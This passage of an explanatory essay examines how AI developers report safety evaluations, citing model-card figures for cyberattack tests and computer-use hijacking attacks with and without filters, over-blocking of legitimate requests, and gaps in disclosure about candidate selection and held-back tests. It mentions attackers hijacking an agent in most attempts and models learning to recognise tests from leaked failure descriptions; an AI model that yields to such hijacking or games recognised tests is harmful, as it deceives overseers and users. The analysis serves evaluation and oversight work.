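Figures from the Opus 4.8 card illustrate the same point with real safeguards. On one cyberattack test, the model scored 78.8% with its filters off and 1.0% with them on, so nearly all the protection came from the filters. The card's critic complained that Anthropic seemed to have tested those filters against ordinary use rather than against people trying to defeat them. In another test, attackers could make up to 200 attempts to hijack the model while it operated a computer. They succeeded 57% of the time even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. Against Mythos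 Preview, an earlier and more capable model, they succeeded about 21% of the time with or without safeguards, so its resistance seems to have come from the model itself.

A developer can also release a more permissive model and rely on strict filters. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards. Of the models compared, it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic released it with cybersecurity filters that had a temporarily wider safety margin, which meant blocking more legitimate requests. Someone who saw only one set of results could think Opus 5.5 was either recklessly permissive or overcautious.

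The filters can change while the weights stay the same, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two levels of safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Help Net Security reports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are equally robust. Blocking fewer requests is an improvement only if most of the blocks it eliminates were mistakes, so readers also need to know the share of harmful requests that still get through. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead, so a complete evaluation has to include that answer.

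The published accounts cover these needs unevenly:

| What a reader needs | What the accounts provide |
|---|---|
| Number of candidates scored | Anthropic describes testing several snapshots. OpenAI gives no number for the GPT-4o update, and the press reports give none for GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| Scores of rejected candidates | OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update has no scores for any version. The press reports describe GPT-6.1 Astra's faults only in words. |
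| Tests that guided training or selection | OpenAI explained which GPT-6 Astra alignment tests it built after training. For Opus 4, much of the explanation came from contributors in an online discussion. |
| Tests kept back until the end | For the Opus 4 alignment assessment, there were none by design. |
| Results with and without safeguards | The Opus 4.8 card gives both for some tests of cyberattacks and hijacking. |

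Much of the missing information would be easy to provide. A developer that keeps a log already knows how many candidates it scored and when it first used each test, and it can publish both without revealing any test items. Detailed descriptions of failures are more sensitive, because they could help attackers, or end up in the training data of later models and teach them to recognise the tests. One of the Opus 4 contributors suggested that neutral experts could instead read the tens of thousands of pages of examples and small tests that a team accumulates, and report whether they agree with its conclusions. The experts would also need to see Anthropic's records of the snapshots it did not release.
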